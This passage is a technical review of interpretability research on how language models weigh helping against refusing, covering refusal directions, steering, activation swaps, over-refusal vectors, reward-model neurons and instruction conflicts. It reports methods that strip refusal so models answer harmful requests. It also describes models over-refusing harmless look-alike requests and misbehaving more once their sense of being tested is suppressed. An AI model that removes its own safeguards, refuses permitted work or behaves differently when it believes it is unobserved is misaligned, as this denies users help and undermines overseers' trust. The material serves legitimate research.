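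The results do not fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction transfers 0.33, about two thirds of what moves refusal lies outside it. About 76% lies outside the 16 moral directions. The experiment shows that most of the input to refusal is not moral content of the kind tested, but it does not identify what that input is. Examining the attention heads did not identify it either. By the paper's measure, it took 67 heads to account for 80% of what attention specifically adds to refusal, and none of the ten most important heads simply passed on the harm signal. Neither the harm direction nor the moral subspace would meet the standard of completeness for the input side of a refusal module.

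Some evidence suggests that moral judgment does affect refusal in OLMo. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction at one layer, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The paper leaves open whether judgment affects refusal or the removed direction merely lies close to the refusal mechanism.

The comparison between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. It uses 42 matched pairs for refusal, 23 from the original run and 19 from a repeat. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive by themselves, and the judgment figures came from one set of requests that both runs shared. Reblitz-Richardson calculated the difference between the two transfers using the original three-direction moral subspace. It was 0.21, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. About 140 pairs would be needed to settle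 the comparison.

OLMo is also an awkward model for studying refusal because it refused only about 17% of requests at the most serious level of a set graded by harmful intent. The interchange test therefore measured movement along the refusal direction, not whether the model changed from answering to refusing. Other experiments on that direction show that the two can differ.

### Llama gives a different answer

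Llama-3.1-8B refuses more often than OLMo, and its refusals seem to depend on a broad range of moral content. The table compares the two models at the same layer and also includes OLMo's result at layer 16.

| Model and layer | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

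In Llama, the moral directions transferred slightly more of refusal than of judgment, while the harm direction alone transferred 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two models, but its result was unclear because it had only 19 pairs. For GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports only a correlation between the harm and refusal directions, not an interchange test.

In the two OLMo rows, the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.42 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 12. This difference matters as much as the contrast with Llama. The rows come from different runs, so the layer may not explain all of it. Still, the layer 12 result gives much weaker support than the layer 16 result to the claim that OLMo's refusal ignores most moral content.

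Removing refusal from Llama damaged its moral judgment, as we would expect if the two share inputs. Accuracy on 48 moral scenarios fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of the refusal component, accuracy fell by 0.08, although the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. In the same test, OLMo's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79 and Qwen's fell from 0.88 to 0.81, both within the range expected by chance.

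Llama's refusal direction therefore fails the separation check. A tester who removed it to observe Llama "without refusal" would also be observing a model with worse moral judgment. Ordinary benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics could miss this because they do not test moral judgment.

### Testing after the decision

An interchange test can find a dependence only if it changes the input before the model uses it. If a tester changes the shop's risk score after the payment check has read it, the payment goes through as before and the score looks irrelevant.

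Reblitz-Richardson came close to making this mistake with Llama. The question was whether adding harmful content to a request affects refusal more than removing it does. If $e$ is the effect of adding it and $d$ the effect of removing it, the asymmetry is

$$A = \frac{|e| - |d|}{|e| + |d|}.$$

$A$ is the difference between the sizes of the effects of adding and removing harmful content, divided by their sum. It is 1 if only adding matters, −1 if only removing matters, and 0 if both matter equally. At layer 16 of Llama, adding harmful content changed refusal by 0.142 and removing it changed refusal by −0.014, so $A = 0.128/0.156 = 0.82$. Adding harmful content seemed to switch refusal on in Llama, but removing it did not seem to switch refusal off. In OLMo, $A$ was −0.20 at the same layer, so removing harmful content had a somewhat larger effect than adding it.

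Removing harmful content reduced refusal in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that Llama's refusal decision occurs before layer 16, so the test at layer 16 had come too late. At layer 12, Llama's asymmetry was −0.28 (interval −0.47 to 0.03), and the latch had disappeared. OLMo's asymmetry at that layer was −0.54, so the difference between the models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26, and Reblitz-Richardson no longer treats it as a finding.

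Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that choosing layer 12 as the place to measure was a matter of judgment, with no rule fixed in advance. The layer lies within the range where removing harmful content had a consistent effect, but even there, two versions of the test gave effects of −0.11 and −0.57. A tester should therefore measure several layers and report all of them, because the choice of a single layer can reverse the conclusion.

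The choice of requests can mislead in a similar way. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama refused 83–100% of the harmful requests, and copying content between pairs raised and lowered refusal erratically. The same copying shifted moral judgment consistently, so the copying worked. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal was too close to its maximum to respond properly, and wrote new pairs that the model refused about half the time.

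The point at which information about harm first becomes readable also doesn't tell us when the decision is made. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear readout at the last prompt token could distinguish ten categories of harm after the first block of the network. It scored 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the best later block reached only 0.94. The information is therefore readable long before the layers at which interventions show that Llama decides.

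Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the same Llama model and found that the persona it adopts can still determine, in the late layers, whether it expresses a refusal. Removing harmful content may therefore no longer change the outcome by layer 16, while other inputs still can.

### Written reasoning as a second route

A reasoning model processes its own chain of thought again as it answers. This text is an unusually convenient interface for testing because a tester can read it without special tools and replace it without editing the activations directly. This convenience does not establish whether the refusal decision depends on the text.

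In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning. The table shows how many requests the model then answered.

| Reasoning | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 39 |
| Rewritten by the model under steering | 48 | 94 |
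| None | Not reported | 70 |

The model still refused most requests under steering when its original reasoning was kept. When it could write new reasoning under steering, it answered nearly all of them. The researchers then stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, and the model still answered 48. The written reasoning can therefore change the decision even when nobody alters the activations directly.

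Steering alone changed 39 decisions, the new reasoning alone changed 48, and the two together changed 94. Even with no overlap, the separate changes would total only 87, so at least 7 decisions changed only when both the activations and the reasoning were changed. A tester who examined steering and reasoning separately would have judged those refusals secure.

Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39 to 70 as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. This is plausible, but their table has no result for a model with neither steering nor reasoning. Removing the reasoning might itself weaken refusal, so less of the 70 would be due to steering. They tested only one model and did not check which parts of the reasoning affected the answer. They noticed that the original reasoning dwelt on ethical objections and the steered version left them out, but they did not remove those passages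 to see whether the decision changed.

Reblitz-Richardson obtained a similar result in GPT-OSS-20B by changing only the reasoning. When the reasoning began with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all 7 harmless requests tested. An argument that the request was harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 when repeated. The component along the refusal direction moved as expected, but the components along about one in five random directions moved as far. The change in behaviour is therefore good evidence that the reasoning affects refusal, but the internal measurement does not show that it does so through the refusal direction.

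The refusal decision can also change at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score from the first token of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last tokens. Safer models showed little or no drop.

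## Can a conflict between helping and refusing be tested at this boundary?

A conflict between helping and refusing can be partly tested at this boundary. A tester with access to the activations can read the harm or refusal signal, set it, block it, or copy it from one request to another. Each of these tests can show something about the conflict that the reply alone does not. But a boundary test predicts the deployed model's reply only if no other route affects the decision. The intervention can also produce the result the tester was looking for.

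### Four tests on an invented model

Take an invented model, far simpler than any real one, that represents each request with two numbers. The first, $h$, is how harmful the request seems, and $u$ is how useful an answer would be. The model calculates

$$s = 2h - u$$

and refuses when $s$ is above 0.5.

| Request | $h$ | $u$ | $s$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a threatening letter to a neighbour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Refuses |
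| Suggest a birthday cake | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | Answers |
| Say which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Answers |

The parent's question about cleaning products is the objective conflict. Suppose the specification tells the model to answer.

Reading the signal corresponds to monitoring, in which engineers record the values that pass between components while a system runs normally. The test passes if $h$ is higher for the cleaning question than for the cake and lower than for the letter, because $h$ then reflects the harmful side of the conflict without exaggerating it. If $h$ were 0.9, the score would be 1.0 and the model would refuse the parent. The tester would know that the model had misjudged the harm, since the same decision rule gives the right reply when $h$ is 0.6. A pass does not show that the model uses $h$ to decide whether to refuse.

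Setting the signal $h$ is the counterpart of using a stub. Increasing $h$ from 0.6 to 0.7 in the cleaning question raises the score to 0.6, and the model refuses. To test the conflict, the tester holds $h$ at 0.6 and changes the request. The letter then scores 1.0 and the cleaning question 0.4, so the model refuses the letter and answers the cleaning question. The model passes because usefulness affects its decision. It would fail if every request switched from an answer to a refusal at the same value of $h$, because that would show that the model applies a fixed limit on harm and never weighs harm against usefulness. The choice of signal matters, because adding a refusal direction in real models raised warranted and mistaken refusals together, which shows only that the tester can force a refusal.

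Blocking the signal resembles fault injection, in which engineers break a component or drop its messages to see how the rest of the system behaves. With $h$ at zero, the letter scores −0.2 and the model writes it. If the tester wants to know whether harm explains the refusals, this is a pass, provided that ordinary answers stay the same. A refusal that persists with $h$ blocked must have another cause, so if a model wrongly refused the parent even then, correcting the harm signal would not fix the problem. An engineer looking for a backup safeguard would instead count the persistent refusal as a pass.

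The tester can swap the signal $h$ between the two requests. Copying $h$ from the letter request into the cake request raises the cake's score from −0.7 to 0.9, and the model refuses. Copying $h$ from the cake request into the letter request lowers the letter's score from 1.6 to 0, and the model answers. Both decisions change with $h$, so the model treats the two requests differently because of harm. If neither decision changed, some other difference between the requests would be responsible.

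A swap can produce the expected decisions without transferring the full difference between the scores. The two original scores are 2.3 points apart, and copying $h$ moves the score by only 1.6 points, about 70% of the difference. Usefulness accounts for the other 30%, which hardly matters for the cake and the letter but can decide the reply in a conflict case, where the score is close to the threshold. In the interchange tests on OLMo and Llama, copying a single harm direction left out even more.

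### A route the tester missed

Now suppose the invented model also has a second route that bypasses both $h$ and $u$ and adds 0.3 to the score when a request mentions poisonous gas. The cleaning question then scores 0.7, so the model refuses it, although the boundary test predicted that the question would score 0.4 and the model would answer it.

The tests on the letter and the cake do not reveal the route, because neither request mentions gas. Even if the route added 0.3 to every request, the model would still refuse the letter and answer the cake request. Only the result of the conflict case would change. A model could therefore pass a test suite made of clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests while mishandling the requests that the suite was meant to protect. Blocking $h$ would not reveal the route either, since the cleaning question would then score −0.5 and the model would answer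 it.

The simplest way to find the route is to run the unaltered model on the same question and compare its reply with the prediction, as in an integration test. The tester can also raise $h$ gradually from a low value. By the formula, the reply to the cleaning question should switch to a refusal when $h$ passes 0.65, but with the hidden route it switches at 0.5. The formula doubles this gap of 0.15, which gives the missing 0.3. For a real model, the tester would have to estimate the formula from other requests, and an error in the estimate would look just like a hidden route.

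### Does over-refusal have its own signal?

Testing would be easier if mistaken refusals had a signal separate from that of warranted ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in five chat models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 7B, Llama-3 8B, and Llama-2 in three sizes. They used 128 harmful requests, 128 harmless ones, and 128 look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

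The researchers computed a true-refusal vector as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, and a false-refusal vector as the difference between look-alikes and harmless requests. The table shows the effect of removing each vector from Llama-2 7B's activations.

| Vector removed | Harmful requests answered | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
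| True-refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False-refusal | 46.1% | 100% |
| False-refusal, without its overlap with true refusal | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The plain false-refusal vector was clearly not specific to mistakes, since removing it also ended nearly half of the warranted refusals. For the last row, Wang and colleagues first took out the part of the false-refusal vector $w$ that lay along the true-refusal vector $\hat{r}$, scaled to length one:

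$$w' = w - \lambda\,\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot w).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, all of the overlap goes, and a smaller value leaves some of it in.

With the adjusted vector, all five models answered more of the look-alikes, with gains of 13 to 51 percentage points, and none answered more than 6.1% of the harmful requests. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point. However, the vector came from the same collection of look-alikes as the main test. On a separate set of safe questions, the largest gain was six points, and two models did slightly worse than before.

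A researcher can therefore remove something in look-alike requests without losing most warranted refusals. It accounts for only part of over-refusal, because the five models still refused between a quarter and three quarters of the look-alikes. In Llama-2 7B, the plain vector had ended all of those refusals, which suggests that the remaining ones depend on the part that overlaps with warranted refusal. The researchers decided which refusals were mistakes when they sorted the requests, so the vector itself doesn't identify mistakes. It may only reflect words like "kill" in harmless contexts.

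Removing only some of the overlap, instead of all of it, shifts the threshold between helping and refusing, so a model answers more requests, both harmless and harmful. With the overlap fully removed, Llama-2 7B refused to tell a user how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. With a little of the overlap left in, it agreed to help but warned that decapitation could harm the fish's health. With more left in, it gave ordinary kitchen instructions. Harmful answers also increased as the researchers left in more of the overlap, quickly in three of the models and much more slowly in Llama-2 13B.

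*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* questions whether there is a single false-refusal vector. Its test requests put sensitive text inside harmless tasks, such as asking whether a sentence about killing is positive or negative. These requests create a very common kind of conflict between objectives, because the model has reason to help with the task but also reason to be cautious about the text. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, activations grouped by task. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to answered requests for the same task than to refused harmful requests.

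The over-refusal direction, averaged over tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. This suggests partial overlap, but the figure comes from a sample with only 48 over-refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis. In an extension to twelve tasks, the similarity was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3 4B, where the two directions are nearly the same.

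The evidence that the direction changes with the task is also strongest in Llama, where the best single direction captured 47% of the over-refusal directions for the various tasks, compared with 80% of the harmful-refusal directions. The gap was only four points in Qwen2.5-7B and six in Gemma-3. Llama also refused 37% of the harmless translation requests but fewer than 2% of requests to label parts of speech. A boundary measured on plain questions may therefore not hold for translation.

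Removing the harmful-refusal direction from Llama cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also cut warranted refusal from 65% to 20%. A steering method adapted to each task did better: it eliminated over-refusal and left warranted refusal at 30%. Warranted refusal still fell by more than half, so even the adapted method did not remove only the mistaken refusals.

The researchers also copied the output of one attention head at a time from a request that the model answered into one that it refused. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals, and no head reversed any of 10 warranted refusals. The decision to answer or refuse does not seem to pass through any single head.

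### Passing for the wrong reason

A swap or a steering test can give the predicted reply through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when the intervention creates an activation that no request would produce. Steering can clearly do this, but a swap can too, even though both values come from real requests. For example, copying the letter's harm value into the cake request gives $h = 0.9$ and $u = 0.9$, and perhaps no real request is both that harmful and that useful.

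Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for most shapes a set of activations can take, swapping individual numbers between enough examples must produce combinations outside the set. They also measure shifts away from the original set for three common methods. One of these adds a difference in means, which is how the refusal direction is usually calculated.

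Their worked example is a small circuit that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It adds up the outputs of three units and chooses A if the total is above zero. One of the units calculates

$$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$$

and outputs the result only if it is positive. The real class A inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$. Both give zero, so this unit plays no part in recognising class A.

The difference in means between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the class B input $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit outputs 0.5, the other two output 0, and the circuit outputs class A. The steering works, but only through a unit that class A inputs never activate. In a larger version of the circuit, the same shift also made a third class more likely when the context changed. A tester who tried the shift in only one context would have missed this side effect.

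Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on what the tester claims. It is no objection to the claim that a direction can force a refusal, but it is an objection to the claim that the model weighs harm against usefulness in this way during ordinary use, which a test of a conflict between objectives is supposed to establish.

Another problem arises when a swap copies only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number is disconnected, meaning it never affects the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

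Suppose a tester runs the network on 1 and copies in the part of the activation from a run on 5 that lies along a direction mixing the first two numbers equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected first number, but the copy spreads the difference over both numbers, so the hidden activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is what the tester would expect if this direction stored the network's input. In ordinary use, however, the signal travels through the third number, which the copy left at 1.

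Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to fill in the final "Mary" in sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | In an MLP layer | In the residual stream |
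|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, copying one direction had a large effect, while copying the full activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. The single direction's effect came mostly from its disconnected part. The residual-stream direction did not have this problem. The researchers consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to this illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it. This offers some reassurance about refusal directions, which usually come from the residual stream.

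They also suggest that dormant routes explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. An edit can open a new route instead of changing the one the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They found that the third number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the real carrier of the signal, fails the same check. Without the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, copying from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The check can therefore reject a sound boundary.

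Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, so a single part can matter without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' reply shows that the check raises false alarms, but a tester still risks choosing a direction that controls the output and learning little about ordinary behaviour from it, because ordinary inputs never use it.

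Neither side could check its view against a real model in which the right answer was known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden routes in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The routes were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers could disable them to see which successful interventions had relied on them. The tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs.

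Liu and Chen found that the method used to choose a direction matters. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping along it produces the desired answer. When they ran it on models with planted routes, 81–100% of its successes on pronouns relied mainly on those routes, except where the routes used only normal-looking neuron values. The training did not favor the model's own mechanism, because the planted routes also gave the right answer.

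Liu and Chen's results suggest that rejecting activations that lie too far from normal ones is not a sufficient safeguard. On the pronoun task, two distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying successes that came through a planted route, because activations from those successes tended to be closer to normal than those from genuine successes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, flags activations beyond a set distance from the average. The kind of distance it uses gave inconsistent results in Liu and Chen's tests.

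Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happened after the intervention. They restricted later neurons to the values those neurons take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.82–1.00 when the hidden route pushed neurons outside their usual range. It fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

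In the unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions, including difference-in-means interventions. When the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged far more, including 49 of 154 successes on verbs. The low rates for standard interventions are encouraging, but the check would have missed nearly all the planted routes that used normal-looking neuron values.

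The experiments give a tester a reason to prefer a refusal direction calculated from averages over one trained to produce the desired replies, like the cones Wollschläger and colleagues found. A trained direction may control refusal better because it works through a route that ordinary requests do not use. However, the experiments did not involve refusal, and choosing a pronoun is much simpler than deciding whether to help.

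### Tests before release

When assessing new models, Anthropic has read and blocked their internal signals. It reports these assessments in documents called system cards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic used several such methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

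Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness that the model did not express in words, then inhibited the model's internal representations of that awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic did this to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In the terms used here, the measurement is monitoring and the inhibition is fault injection.

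In a similar experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed directions associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased, according to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical blog post by savvyoverthinking. The largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, where a model helps when it should refuse. Some refusals in ordinary tests may have depended on the model recognising the test, or the suppression may have disrupted the model more generally. Suppressing random directions of equal strength would help to separate these explanations, as it did in the experiments on refusal.

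Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, describes an automated process that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation was in the top 1% of its values. In one case, a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. If the label is right, this resembles a payment check that receives a risk score of 95 and accepts the payment anyway.

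Steering can also be part of the released product. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the June 2026 system card, where Anthropic announced hidden safeguards, including steering vectors, to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. After strong objections, Anthropic replaced them within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model. If the hidden steering had remained, tests on the unsteered model would not have covered the version that some users received.

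## Where else do competing objectives meet inside a model?

Competing objectives also meet outside refusal, because models settle many conflicts without refusing. In small models that score replies, helpfulness and harmlessness rely on many of the same neurons but need them set differently. In chat models, researchers can predict from the activations whether a reply will follow the developer's instruction or the user's, although few of those replies contain a refusal. Testing only the refusal boundary would miss both kinds of conflict.

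### Models that score replies

The preference models that Bai and colleagues trained are now usually called reward models. They score replies during training, so the chat model learns whatever balance between helping and avoiding harm the scores reflect.

The training data are pairs of replies to a request $p$, in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, y^+) - r(p, y^-)\big),$$

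where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other. Helpfulness data tend to raise the scores of informative replies, while harmlessness data often raise the scores of refusals.

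Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for where helpfulness and harmlessness meet inside a model. They used six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. They trained each on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, on the harmlessness data, and on both, using three random seeds each time, which gave 54 reward models. The table shows how often these models preferred the right reply to requests that a model should refuse and to requests that only sound alarming.

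| Training data | Refusal is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialists barely distinguish the two sets, since one nearly always prefers a refusal and the other an answer. The mixed models distinguish them but make more mistakes on each set than the specialist suited to that set.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked at the cases that at least one specialist got right. On average, the mixed models got 62% of these right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. This is a harsh standard, because if one model always refuses and another always answers, at least one of them will be right in almost every case.

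### Neurons that both objectives use

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked at neurons, here meaning units inside an MLP. They scored neuron $j$ by its average activation on the data for one objective:

$$s_j(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[a_j(x)].$$

They scored the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness data and the harmlessness specialist on harmlessness data, then kept the top 10% of neurons from each. The two lists overlapped by about 50%. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, which is high because the top neurons cluster in the late layers.

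The paper reports that the shared neurons make up under 5% of all neurons, which is consistent with the lists having just under half of their members in common. But the paper defines overlap as the Jaccard index, and an index of 50% would make the shared neurons about 6.7% of all neurons.

The researchers next removed different groups of neurons from the mixed models. Before this, the models averaged 61.0% accuracy on harmlessness tests and 50.5% on helpfulness tests.

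| Neurons removed | Change on harmlessness tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons matter most, but this does not yet show that the objectives conflict there. A neuron that is very active on any text would appear on both lists, and removing it would damage the model's performance in general. The comparison with random lists does not rule this out, since those lists do not favour active neurons.

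Patching gives better evidence. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness specialist and then from the harmlessness specialist, and recorded whether each patch raised or lowered accuracy on each task. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. If the shared neurons only carried general information about the text, the two patches should usually have moved accuracy in the same direction.

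On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, the score that results when three quarters of the comparisons disagree and one quarter agree. Randomly chosen neurons and neurons on only one list both scored +0.38. The shared neurons therefore tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist supplied their values. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.04 and random ones +0.09, so the two copies agreed about as often as they disagreed. Almost all the evidence for conflict comes from the harmlessness tests.

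Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the top neurons for each objective hold back the opposing one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing these neurons from the harmlessness specialists lowered their scores on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised their scores on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness specialists, the same step lowered helpfulness scores by 7 points and raised harmlessness scores by about 5. But the harmlessness specialists' accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusal was right, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering was right. Both figures moved towards the 50% expected by chance, and the reward scores also bunched closer to zero. Almost any damage could have produced the same gain, because a model that is right 6% of the time can hardly get worse.

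### From small reward models to chat models

A reward model scores a finished reply, while a chat model generates its reply token by token, so the neurons that determine the score need not correspond to those that determine what the chat model writes.

Model size may also affect how much accuracy a mixed model loses. On held-out data, the smallest mixed SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate than the average of its two specialists, and the largest was 1 point less accurate. GPT-2 showed no such trend, and its largest mixed model lost about 6 points. Removing the top neurons had little effect on the GPT-2 Large specialists, so the method may not have found the important neurons in them.

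Bai and colleagues had compared a much wider range of sizes. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million weights but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggested that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the standard that suits it, and that larger models may be better at the first step. If so, the conflict in a large model would depend more on how it classifies the request than on neurons that serve both standards. Bai and colleagues also found that large models could learn to judge summaries with no loss on either objective, so sharing a network is not enough to create a conflict.

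There is some evidence of the same pattern in models that write text. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion weights each to be either harmless or helpful. They ranked neurons by how much training changed their activations. About 15,000 of the top neurons were the same for both objectives, while training for reasoning changed a rather different set.

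Chen and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful version into the harmless one while it generated text. This made the replies more helpful and less safe in all three models. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The researchers think this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

The training method may have produced more overlap than ordinary training would. It could only strengthen or weaken the output of MLP neurons, leaving the original weights and the attention layers unchanged, so both objectives had to work by changing neuron activations. Still, the result shows that two objectives can compete for the same neurons in a model that writes replies.

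### Conflicts between other values

Developers ask models to balance other values besides helping and avoiding harm. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied ten values, including honesty, privacy, fairness and autonomy. One of their test requests was for a way to remove a wasp nest without professional help. A separate language model rated how well each reply preserved the two values in tension, and the difference between the ratings showed which value the reply had preserved better.

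The researchers tested whether one direction could represent many of these conflicts. In the simplest version, each value $i$ has a loading $\lambda_i$, and $z$ is the activation's position along a shared axis. The predicted margin between two values is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z.$$

Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.5, privacy 0.2 and helpfulness −0.7. At $z = 2$, honesty beats helpfulness by 2.4 and privacy beats helpfulness by 1.8. The formula then predicts that honesty beats privacy by 0.6, even if the researchers never used examples of that conflict.

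These predictions worked fairly well for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy. In two Qwen models, a version of the axis built from fewer conflicts ranked honesty and privacy in the wrong order. The axis seems mainly to separate going along with the user from holding back.

This axis captures more than the refusal direction. When Che and Wu removed a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, most of the predictive signal remained. They could also read the signal at the end of the prompt, before the reply began. With some labelled examples of the conflict in question, this readout scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that saw only the text and 0.5 for guessing. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the predicted directions changed the balance between values by an average of 43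 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3 points for random directions. For conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy, testers can therefore measure and adjust this axis as well as refusal.

### When the developer and the user disagree

Conflicts also arise when the system prompt and the user give different instructions. Developers generally want the system prompt to take priority, an arrangement known as the instruction hierarchy. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy at once. In one pair, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Other prompts put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people with different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

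Zeng trained linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The probes' scores rose quickly and levelled off around layer 10 of 32, at above 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The directions for the three kinds of social authority resembled one another, but the direction for system prompts was nearly at right angles to all of them. The model therefore has no single "authority" signal that a tester could use for every conflict between instructions.

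Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the model's choice of first word. In 26% of the system–user prompts, one instruction made that word more likely and the other made it less likely, which Zeng counts as detecting the conflict. The system prompt favoured the chosen word in only 11% of those cases. In prompts where a majority disagreed with a minority, opposing contributions were rarer (16%), but the majority's instruction prevailed in 72% of those cases.

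Zeng tried to transfer the majority's influence to the system prompt by adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of conflict. This failed, as replies became shorter whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following in general. But it could just as well be shortening replies regardless of instructions, since the test used one question and a random vector also had some effect.

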